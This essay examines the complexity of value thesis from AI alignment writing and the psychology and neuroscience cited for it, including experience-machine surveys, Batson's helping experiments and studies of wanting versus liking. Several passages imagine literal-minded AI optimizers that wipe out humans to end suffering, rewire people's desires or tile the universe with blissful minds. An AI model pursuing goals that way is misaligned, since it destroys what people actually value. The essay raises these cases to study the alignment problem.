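# The complexity of value thesis and the evidence from psychology and neuroscience

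## What does the complexity of value thesis claim?

The complexity of value thesis is the claim that no short description can specify what people value. On this view, any proposal that people are really after one thing, such as happiness, survival, or the spread of their genes, leaves out most of what they value. Writers on artificial intelligence gave the thesis its present form between 2007 and 2012, because they wanted to know what goal could safely be written into a very capable machine. But the thesis is about people, and its defenders have drawn heavily on psychology and neuroscience to support it.

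The complexity of value thesis has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, people value many different things for their own sake, and no single one of them, including pleasure, is the purpose of all the others. The algorithmic version is more precise and much stronger. It holds that even the shortest computer program that could distinguish what people value from what they don't would be long.

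### Final values and Frankena's list

The thesis is about final values, meaning things a person values for their own sake, rather than instrumental values, which a person values for what they bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer on AI who did most to formulate the thesis, calls final values "terminal". His *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who can give a sick sister penicillin. This person wants her to live for its own sake, but wants to give the penicillin only as a means to that, and would switch to a better drug. People want countless things as means, such as bus tickets and tin openers, so a long list of values supports the thesis only if it stays long after the instrumental ones are removed.

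Defenders usually cite a list from the moral philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (second edition, 1973). It contains nearly forty things, depending on how one counts, that people seem to value for their own sake. These include life, health, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, fair distribution, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, almost every philosopher who has said what is good in itself has named something on the list.

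Some of the items might still be means to others. Perhaps people want freedom only because free people are happier. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, tests whether A is only a means to B by asking whether a very powerful agent that cares about B alone would still choose A. A weak agent that can only nudge human affairs might add a little freedom to add a little happiness, but a powerful one has better options and would probably end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness and no freedom. Readers who find something missing from that outcome want freedom for something besides happiness. Most claims that people do A only to get B face the same problem once someone looks for a C that yields more B than A does.

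The last step of the test relies on the judgement that something is missing from the happy brains. A convinced hedonist finds nothing missing, so the test will not persuade them.

### What "no short description" means

Frankena's list can be short only because the reader already knows what friendship is and can tell it from flattery. A machine without that knowledge would need all of it spelled out, and the algorithmic form of the thesis concerns the length of that full description.

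Computer scientists measure such lengths by Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of zeros and ones, is the length in bits of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that prints the object and stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The first million binary digits of pi also have very low complexity, because they follow from a short formula even though they look random. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, which hardly matters for long objects.

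Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program that produces an object proves that the object is simple, but failing to find one does not prove that it is complex. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but most people who did not recognize the digits would fail to find it. A critic could therefore refute the thesis with one good example, while its defenders can only show that it is likely.

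For values, the object in question is a utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes. Arbital's claim is that no utility function covering Frankena's list would fit into one page of code. Two restrictions keep this plausible. First, a short instruction such as "work out what people would want and do that" may well exist, but Arbital excludes such instructions as "meta" solutions because the machine would have to get the missing information from people. Second, Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. There might be a tiny program that replays evolution over and over, discards a hundred billion intelligent species and stops at one much like ours. It would specify human values, but it would take an impossible amount of computing time and treat the discarded species appallingly. The strict statement that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity could therefore be false while everything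 its defenders care about remained true. For the thesis to be true, Arbital requires only that nobody has a reliable, practicable and acceptable way to specify good goals briefly.

### Why people wanted the thesis, and how it developed

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to make paperclips. That alone does not make a decent machine hard to build, because if goodness fitted into five lines of code, someone could type them in. If the complexity of value thesis is true, goodness cannot be specified that briefly. The thesis also suggests that good behaviour will not generalise from familiar cases to new ones as factual knowledge does. Reasoning about facts has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence", and a mind that learns it on one problem can use it on another. If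 goodness has no such core, a machine that acts well in familiar cases may still act very badly in a new one.

Yudkowsky set out the thesis in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, including two from November 2007. *Thou Art Godshatter* traces the variety of human values to evolution. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery to replace the real thing. Yudkowsky would refuse the pills, however good they were. He concludes that he has many final values, including art, love, freedom and friendship, and that none of them reduces strictly to anything else.

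The algorithmic version appears in Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007), a reply to people who kept offering him a one-line goal for a superintelligence. He writes that a utility function can have any number of terms and that human values have "high Kolmogorov complexity", so we should no more expect to compress a morality into a simple function than a large computer file into 10 bits. He also argues that people make one-line goals persuasive by appealing to other things they value. For example, someone who proposes that a machine should maximise complexity might defend this by saying that it would then encourage mothers to love their children, which shows that the speaker cares about mothers' love. A person who really valued complexity would approve of mothers' love only because it is complex.

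In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky added that values are easy to break as well as complicated. His best-known example is a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition, which replays a single excellent experience forever. The post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (January 2010) accepted that values are complex but warned that agents with complex values could still produce a simple future. Yudkowsky's conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argued that designers should have machines learn human values in detail rather than rely on any simple design. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm then added the laboratory evidence in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), a chapter they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), where Yudkowsky also worked.

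### Intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility

Arbital derives the thesis from three sub-propositions. One of them, intrinsic complexity, is the claim that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with a conversation in which someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that collect high rewards. When the person objects, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and later a human in a perfect simulation. The person then has to explain that relationships should be with real people, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that the earlier ones did not settle.

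Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce human values to one simple principle fail. The classic attempt is Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure. More recently, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed reducing it to the compression of sensory information. Incompressibility also includes the stronger claim that no simple instruction would produce good outcomes in some other way. Showing that every reduction fails would not establish this stronger claim, because a short instruction might conceivably lead to a good world without describing anyone's values.

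Fragility is the claim that leaving out or distorting a small part of human values would destroy most of the worth of the outcome. A machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it, for instance because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a page by members of the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, compares this to dialling a friend's telephone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that fragility is different from complexity, since a telephone number is fragile despite being very short, whereas a large photograph can survive the loss of many of its millions of bits.

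### The counting argument

The main general reason given on Arbital for expecting values to be incompressible is a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Shortening a string by k bits or more requires a program of at most n − k bits that prints it. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 such programs, and each prints at most one string. So the fraction of n-bit strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is less than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ = 2¹⁻ᵏ.

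With n = 20 and k = 10, for example, there are 1,048,576 strings and at most 2,047 programs short enough, so fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed that far. Arbital's example is compressing a string of 1,000 bytes to 990. The 10 bytes saved are 80 bits, so fewer than 2⁻⁷⁹ of the strings qualify, or about one in 600 billion trillion. (Arbital gives "fewer than 1 in 1024", which is correct but a much looser bound.) Strings that can be compressed to 10 bytes are far rarer still. By this reasoning, if a full statement of human values takes 1,000 bytes, we should expect every clever scheme for shortening it to fail.

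The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a probability only for a string drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Hardly any files on real computers are like that. English prose, photographs and tables of planetary positions can all be compressed because the processes that produced them have regularities. Human values also came from such processes, including evolution and upbringing. The two sides disagree about whether these processes left a pattern short enough to state, so treating values as a random draw assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

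It is also hard to reconcile with Arbital's own account of good reasoning, half of which is a preference for simpler hypotheses. Anyone who applies that preference to the rule behind human values will start by giving short rules more weight than long ones. Evidence may then count against the short rules, but it has to be evidence about people. Arbital concedes that no single demonstration refutes every proposed reduction at once.

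### The Golem Genie and the 2012 chapter

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are "complex and difficult to specify", which is a weaker and vaguer claim than one stated in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. They first replace the word "intelligence", which has flattering associations, with "optimization power", the ability to reach one's goals whatever they are. They then present a thought experiment, review the evidence from cognitive science, and propose what machines should aim at.

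The Golem Genie thought experiment is named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what its maker orders. An unstoppable genie that takes every instruction literally announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. If someone gives it hedonistic utilitarianism, the doctrine that one ought to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience.

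Muehlhauser and Helm then consider giving the same kind of machine other goals. A machine told to minimise suffering would find a painless way to kill all humans. One told to satisfy human desires would probably rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground, which is much easier than building a world that suits the desires they have. Rules such as "do not harm humans" still leave the problem of defining "harm". A machine that learns its ethics from examples may learn the wrong pattern.

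Muehlhauser and Helm call these cases intuition pumps, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for stories that draw out an intuition, and acknowledge that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They leave about a dozen untested, including rule utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The genie thought experiment is therefore evidence against the theories they test, but some other short theory might still work.

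They close by proposing that a machine should pursue the values people would have at reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's values and judgements fit together after full reflection. They suggest that those values "might be simpler and easier to specify" than present ones. This is a large concession from two defenders of the thesis, because it confines their claim to the values people have now.

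### Three claims about people

The evidence in the chapter bears on three separate claims that are easy to confuse: that people have many values, that these values do not reduce to pleasure, and that people only partly know what their values are.

The claim about pleasure could mean psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain, or value hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, whatever people desire. Experiments can count against psychological hedonism, but a value hedonist can accept all their results and reply that people often desire things that are not good in themselves.

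Each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky allows that different kinds of happiness might be measured on scales that do not convert into one another. Someone might live for the pleasures of food, music and company, refuse to trade one for another, and know this about themselves. They would have several final values, all of them pleasures. A scholar who cares only for knowledge, and knows it, has a single final value that is not pleasure. A man who sincerely believes he lives for duty, but is moved only by the pleasure of self-approval, is a hedonist who has one final value and does not know what it is.

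The three claims together also do not imply high Kolmogorov complexity. A man could want every prime number below one million written down, each for its own sake, while taking no pleasure in the work and believing he does it for the money. He has 78,498 final values, none of them is pleasure, and he is wrong about his own motives, but a program of a few lines can list all the primes he wants written down. Conversely, if worthwhile happiness takes as much explaining as the conversation on Arbital suggests, a person who wanted only that would have one value with a very long description. Deriving the algorithmic thesis from the three claims requires a further premise, that no common rule generates the many values, and studies of motivation rarely test for such a rule.

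The claim that values are many resembles value pluralism, the position in ethics that several distinct things are good in themselves and that no single good underlies them. But pluralism doesn't imply that what is good takes long to describe. A pluralist who recognised seven goods, each easy to define, would have no reason to accept the complexity thesis. A philosopher who thought that beauty alone is good might well accept it if beauty resisted definition. Pluralists also dispute whether anyone can weigh one good against another. The complexity thesis doesn't depend on the answer, since a utility function with a thousand terms and an exact exchange rate between each pair is still complex. The LessWrong Wiki allows for another difference between the two positions, since perhaps only some of the values people hold matter morally, and those form a manageable set.

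Muehlhauser and Helm arrange their evidence by discipline. On motivation they cite an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients (1992), and books by Wilson (2002) and Laird (2007). On moral judgement they cite Greene (2008), Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), and three studies of smell and cleanliness, by Baron and Thomley (1994), Schnall and colleagues (2008), and Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan (2010). Their sources on how the brain assigns value include Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), De Martino and colleagues (2009), Rangel and Hare (2010), Daw and colleagues (2011), and Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2011). Against the reduction to pleasure they rely mainly on the reader's dislike of worlds full of bliss, and add Aldridge and Berridge (2009) and Smith and colleagues (2009) on how the brain produces pleasure. Sorted by claim, the main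 works are these:

| Claim | Works cited | Finding, as Muehlhauser and Helm report it |
|---|---|---|
| Values are many | Rangel, Camerer and Montague; Daw and colleagues | The brain values actions both by their past rewards (model-free valuation) and by their likely results (model-based valuation) |
| Values are many | Rangel and Hare | The brain may add up separate values for the many properties of one thing |
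| Values are many | De Martino and colleagues; Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel | The value of a thing depends on a shifting reference point, such as ownership or visual attention |
| Values do not reduce to pleasure | Aldridge and Berridge; Smith and colleagues | Pleasure is a "gloss" that particular brain regions add to a sensation |
| People partly do not know their values | Johansson and colleagues | Men gave reasons for choosing a face they had in fact rejected |
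| People partly do not know their values | Gazzaniga | A split-brain patient invented a reason for getting up and walking |
| People partly do not know their values | Wilson; Laird | Many motives work unconsciously, and people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's |
| People partly do not know their values | Greene; Cushman, Young and Greene | Moral judgement by rules is largely emotional, and the reasons often come afterwards |
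| People partly do not know their values | Baron and Thomley; Schnall and colleagues; Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan | Smells and a feeling of cleanliness change moral judgements |

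## Do people want anything besides pleasure?

Muehlhauser and Helm expect their readers to recoil from a universe full of blissful minds, and they treat that reaction as evidence that people want more than pleasure. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over a smaller version of the same case, which Robert Nozick described in *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick asks whether you would let neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you actually floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would pick your experiences from a large library beforehand, and once inside you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside to look after them.

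Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug into the experience machine because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and many want contact with something deeper than a world that humans built. He then imagined other machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you want to be, and a result machine produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. Nozick thought that people would still object to machines living their lives for them. If he is right, people want several things besides pleasant experience, but his only evidence about the later machines was his own reactions.

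### The argument from the machine

The case against hedonism runs as follows:

1. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure than the life people have now.
2. Most people would refuse the machine, even after setting aside their duties to others and any doubts about whether it works.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that they want contact with reality for its own sake.
4. So most people want something besides their own pleasure.
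5. The best explanation of so many people wanting contact with reality for its own sake is that it is good in itself.
6. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good in itself.

Premises 1 to 3, about pleasure and motivation, lead to step 4, which contradicts psychological hedonism. The argument doesn't challenge value hedonism until premise 5, which moves from what people want to what is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns that this move is not a deduction. Most people value wealth, for example, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake.

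Most of the philosophers who ran experiments on the machine were interested in value hedonism, here the view that only pleasure is good for a person. The complexity of value thesis is about what people value, so its defenders can stop at step 4. A single person who really wanted something besides pleasure would refute psychological hedonism, because it is a claim about everybody, so defenders don't need the word "most" to refute it. But to show that a typical person has several final values, they need the refusals to be common as well as sincere.

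Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out a similar argument and say that the experiments cast doubt on it in two ways. The people who refuse may not be a large majority once the scenario is described without distracting details, and they may have some reason for refusing other than caring about reality.

### How much of the refusal survives?

When the philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, only 16 per cent said that they would plug in. This supports premise 2 less strongly than it seems to, because many of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of them rejected something Nozick had stipulated, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers attributed another 10 per cent of the refusals to overactive imagination, because these people found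 the machine scary or unnatural. If the two groups did not overlap, about 47 per cent of everyone he asked refused without making either mistake. This figure may be too low, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

Professional philosophers are not much better than lay people at following the thought experiment's rules. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of the lay people.

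Felipe De Brigard (2010) raised a more serious doubt, about premise 3. If people refuse the machine because they want reality, they should also want to leave a machine they are already in. He asked students to imagine that a stranger at the door tells them their whole life so far has been a simulation, which they entered by mistake. They can go back to their real life or stay connected. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, anyone who stays will lose all memory of the conversation.

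De Brigard used several versions of this story, with 24 students for each. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results of three. When he said nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose to return to it. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent did. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, the students split evenly. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the result of reversing the choice, but the figure belongs to the prison version alone.)

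De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) gives everyday examples. When experimenters rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap for free, only about 10 per cent did. In another study, two groups of electricity customers with different services chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent preferred the one labelled as their present service, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's service. People might prefer their present lives for the same reason, whether or not those lives are real.

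This reply defends value hedonism well, but it helps psychological hedonism much less. A person who keeps a familiar life when offered a more pleasant one is still turning down pleasure. Weijers describes the bias as giving things a value beyond their usefulness. So if De Brigard is right, people may not care about reality as such, but they do care about something other than how pleasant their lives will be. A psychological hedonist would do better to deny premise 1 and say that people don't believe the unfamiliar life would be more pleasant. Besides the status quo, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) mentions risk aversion, which a hedonist can use as an explanation.

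To remove the bias, Weijers wrote a new story for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose the machine or reality for good. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and society and say which would be best for Boris. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

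That is about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to cancelling the status quo. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens the pull of one's present life, so status quo bias explains at most 24 of the 40 points. Over 45 per cent of participants still thought Boris should take the real life, though they had every reason to expect it would be less pleasant.

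Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the other 54.5 per cent might value reality too. They could care about both pleasure and reality but decide that the difference in pleasure matters more in Boris's case. De Brigard's results fit this reading, since 87 per cent of his students preferred the machine to prison but only 50 per cent preferred it to Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants said he should choose the real life.

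Rowland did not let people answer that it made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a severe flaw. I doubt it matters much.

Participants who saw no difference between the two lives should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 explained their answer by saying that the choice made no difference. Rowland's result is good evidence that people care about reality. The study's main limitation is that it doesn't measure how much they care, because even a very slight preference for reality is enough to decide a choice between two equally happy lives.

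Two newer surveys by Weijers give a better idea of what people are attached to. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine, in a tidied version of Nozick's story, and 58 per cent said they should refuse. He then told 101 others that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact forever, whatever the respondent chose. Of this group, 32 per cent said they should refuse. Weijers concludes that people value reality much less without their families. But in both versions the machine supplies enhanced copies of the people you love, and you never notice the substitution. Someone who wanted only pleasure would have little reason to care whether the real people were still outside, so the 26-point drop suggests that many in the first group refused for the sake of those people.

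In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 per cent of people accepted an experience machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that produced pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill is a different thought experiment, because it changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world. The 47 per cent who refused the pill would have kept their contact with reality even if they had taken it, so they must have had some other objection, perhaps that they wanted their feelings to suit what was happening to them.

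More recently, Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, had participants choose on behalf of other people whose beliefs differed from the truth. Of the participants, 22 per cent treated a person's welfare as depending only on what that person believed, 42 per cent treated it as independent of beliefs, and 29 per cent considered both beliefs and facts. So 71 per cent gave weight to facts the person did not know.

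In Nozick's original version, 84 per cent of people refuse the machine. In versions where the machine is clearly more pleasant and the alternative is an ordinary life, between a third and three fifths refuse. Premise 2, as Nozick's followers usually state it, is therefore too strong. Step 4 still holds if "most people" is changed to "many people", and this weaker claim is still a problem for psychological hedonism. The remaining difficulty is that Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for someone, and people do not always want what they judge to be best.

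### Choosing to be less happy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave about 2,700 Americans pairs of options. In one pair, the first job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and the second pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. The participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

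The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. In the other 17 per cent, people chose the option they expected to leave them less happy or satisfied. They systematically chose the better-paid option more often than they expected it to make them happier, and also gave extra weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

These choices were all hypothetical, but the same four economists later found something similar in a real decision. In 2014 they reported a survey of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The weight that features such as prestige had in the students' rankings differed substantially from the weight they had in the students' expected happiness.

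Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos (2017), in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?*, asked a large sample of British and American adults to choose between lives with more happiness and lives with more income, physical health, family, career success or education. On average, people preferred happiness to all of these except health, but many gave up some happiness for one of the other goods.

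A hedonist can fairly object to all three surveys that psychological hedonism is about pleasure and pain over time, which an answer to "Which would make you happier?" may not measure. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* makes the related point that people have many different feelings at different times, and that each person combines them in their own way under a word like "happiness". Someone who takes the job with less sleep may expect to be less happy in general but to have more moments of pride. The objection is harder to apply to people who give up happiness for their family's sake, unless they value their family's happiness only as a means to their own pleasure. Social psychologists have tried to test that possibility.

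### Batson's experiments on helping

If you help someone in distress, you may want their suffering to end, or you may only want to stop feeling bad about it. Psychological hedonism allows only the second motive, as does psychological egoism, the broader view that people ultimately desire only their own good. C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, saw that the two motives lead to different behaviour when leaving is easy, because leaving can end your own distress but not the other person's.

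In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson and colleagues (1981) showed 44 women students a videotape of an actress, "Elaine", who posed as another student and appeared to receive painful electric shocks. The experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place. In the easy-escape condition, a participant who said no could leave without seeing any more shocks. In the hard-escape condition, she had to keep watching. The researchers varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either much like her own or very different.

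Both theories predict that participants with little empathy will mostly leave if leaving is easy. They disagree about those with strong empathy. If these women are also trying to relieve their own distress, an easy escape should reduce their helping too. If they want Elaine to stop suffering, it should make little difference. The percentages who offered to take the shocks were:

| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
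|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18 | 64 |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91 | 82 |

Each group had only 11 women, so the 91 per cent is 10 people and the 18 per cent is 2. The difference is still much too large to dismiss as chance, and Batson's altruistic hypothesis predicts it.

Critics replied that leaving the room ends only one kind of distress. A woman who feels for Elaine may still expect to feel guilty or to keep thinking about her. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker (2009) tested the second possibility by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt strong empathy still tended to help.

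Other critics proposed that people help because empathy makes them sad and helping cheers them up. In support of this explanation, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) found that empathic participants helped less if they received money or praise beforehand. Batson and colleagues (1989) then told some participants that an upcoming experience would improve their mood whether or not they helped. Empathic participants still helped about as much, although they no longer needed to help to feel better.

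A third proposal was that empathic people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy. If so, they should want news of that person most when it is likely to be good. Batson and colleagues (1991) offered participants an update on a person in need and varied the odds that she had improved. The empathic participants' interest did not rise steadily with the odds.

In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues objected again, this time arguing that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so that helping her is partly helping oneself. This may threaten Batson's claim that the helping is selfless, but it does little to support hedonism, since a woman who takes electric shocks because she sees something of herself in Elaine still isn't doing it for pleasure.

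Batson eliminates egoistic explanations one by one. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that experiments of this kind had not refuted hedonism and perhaps could not, because a helper might always have some other pleasure or pain in mind. They are right as a matter of logic, but each new explanation also has to fit all the earlier results, and hedonists now need several different hidden motives to explain what Batson explains with one.

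A more ordinary worry is that the samples were small. William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a large preregistered version online, in which participants could write supportive messages to someone in trouble. Telling people to imagine the other person's feelings, a standard way of producing empathy in this research, did not clearly increase it. Participants who felt more empathic concern did write more helpful messages, and feelings about themselves did not explain the difference. This supports Batson's account of what empathy does, but the evidence is only correlational. The instructions' failure to clearly increase empathy also casts some doubt on the experiments that relied on them.

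### Pleasant thoughts and thoughts of pleasure

Psychological hedonists could argue that people always choose what is most pleasant to imagine, which is a better reply than listing hidden rewards. On this view, people who refuse the experience machine presumably dislike the thought of floating in a tank and like the thought of a real life. Likewise, a woman who helps Elaine finds the thought of Elaine's relief more pleasant than the thought of leaving. Matthew Silverstein (2000) defended hedonism along these lines, arguing that pleasure determines how all our desires form, including the desire for reality.

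Even if he is right about how desires form, it doesn't follow that those desires are for pleasure. A father might make a will so that his daughter can buy a house after his death. He enjoys imagining her in the house, and that enjoyment may be what moves him to call the lawyer. But if he wanted the enjoyment itself, he could keep imagining the house without paying for a will. Or he could take a drug that made him falsely believe he had signed one. The drug would give him the same pleasant thought for the rest of his life, but most fathers would refuse it.

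As the hedonist can point out, the father finds the thought of taking the drug unpleasant, but he finds it unpleasant because he wants his daughter to have the house. Nozick makes the same point about a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose wife is secretly unfaithful. The man enjoys their admiration and love because he thinks they are real, and he wants them to be real.

Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, gave a general form of this argument in 1726. He said that most pleasures come from getting something we already wanted, so we must be able to want things other than pleasure. Sober and Wilson reply that a person could want food before enjoying it and still want it only because they expect to enjoy it. They are right, which is why the drug and machine cases matter. In those cases, a person can have the pleasure without the thing, and many people still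 want the thing.

Someone can think that pleasure and desire are very closely connected without being a psychological hedonist. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Declan Smithies holds that wanting something is just being disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. His example is Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who loves Demetrius. She enjoys imagining that he loves her, and it pains her to know that he doesn't. She already feels the pleasure while imagining, so it can't be what she is still hoping for, which is that Demetrius will love her. Smithies therefore says that we want many things besides pleasure for their own sake, and his theory is equally compatible with a long or short list of final values.

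The psychological hedonist can only reply that people who turn down pleasure still desire it unconsciously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has shown that such desires exist. It is also unclear what would count as evidence against them if refusing a lifetime of bliss does not. The evidence fits much better with the more modest claim that people want pleasure a great deal, often more than anything else they are offered, but also want some other things enough to give up pleasure for them. Even the idea that pleasure produces all our desires is open to doubt, since neuroscientists have found that animals and people can want a reward without enjoying it.

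## Does the brain separate wanting from liking?

Luke Muehlhauser suspected that intuitions about the experience machine might mislead people about their own desires, so in a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong he added evidence from neuroscience about two parts of the brain's response to reward. Liking is the pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it. Either can occur unconsciously, so neuroscientists often write the words in quotation marks. A person can "want" a cigarette in this sense while sincerely planning to quit smoking.

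For decades researchers mistook wanting for pleasure. Rats and people with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would press a switch to stimulate themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and researchers assumed they enjoyed it. But according to Muehlhauser's *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2011), a companion to his post, the transcripts show that the current usually made people want more of it without giving them pleasure, and sometimes only made them unpleasantly nervous. A few people did enjoy it. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, was also thought of as "the pleasure chemical", and most of the experiments below test whether it causes pleasure.

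### How to measure pleasure in a rat

Researchers can gauge how much a rat likes a taste by watching its reactions. When a rat tastes sugar, it sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. When it tastes very strong salt, it gapes and shakes its head. Human infants and chimpanzees make similar faces. Researchers usually run the liquid straight into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, film the rat and count its reactions in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to approach the liquid or choose to drink it, so the test can pick up pleasure even in an animal with no motivation to seek food.

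The rats' faces also change with bodily state, much as human reports of pleasure do. Hungry rats react more positively to sugar, and hungry people say that food tastes better. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls this effect alliesthesia and gives other examples, such as the pleasure of warmth to someone who is cold. This parallel is a good reason to treat the faces as a measure of pleasure. However, infants born without most of the cortex make these faces too, so making them doesn't prove that an animal consciously feels anything. A hedonist who means conscious enjoyment can fairly ask for human evidence as well.

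Researchers measure wanting by an animal's approach and effort. They first teach the animal that a cue, such as a tone or a lever that slides into the cage, predicts a reward. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that the cue has acquired incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, it will work just to make the cue appear, and the cue makes it try harder to get the reward.

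Researchers have also located some of the neurons that produce liking. Berridge's *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where opioids amplify the pleasure of a taste. According to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, an opioid drug in the ventral pallidum hotspot increases the number of liking faces. If researchers destroy or switch off the neurons there, even sugar produces disgust. These interventions are more informative than brain scans, because brain activity during pleasure might be an effect of the pleasure and not its cause.

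Muehlhauser and Helm had these hotspots in mind when they called pleasure a "gloss" that the brain adds to a sensation. Wanting depends on a much larger and more robust network that includes dopamine, as Berridge and Robinson explain in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*. The two systems overlap, and stimulating a hotspot usually increases both wanting and liking.

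### Changing one without the other

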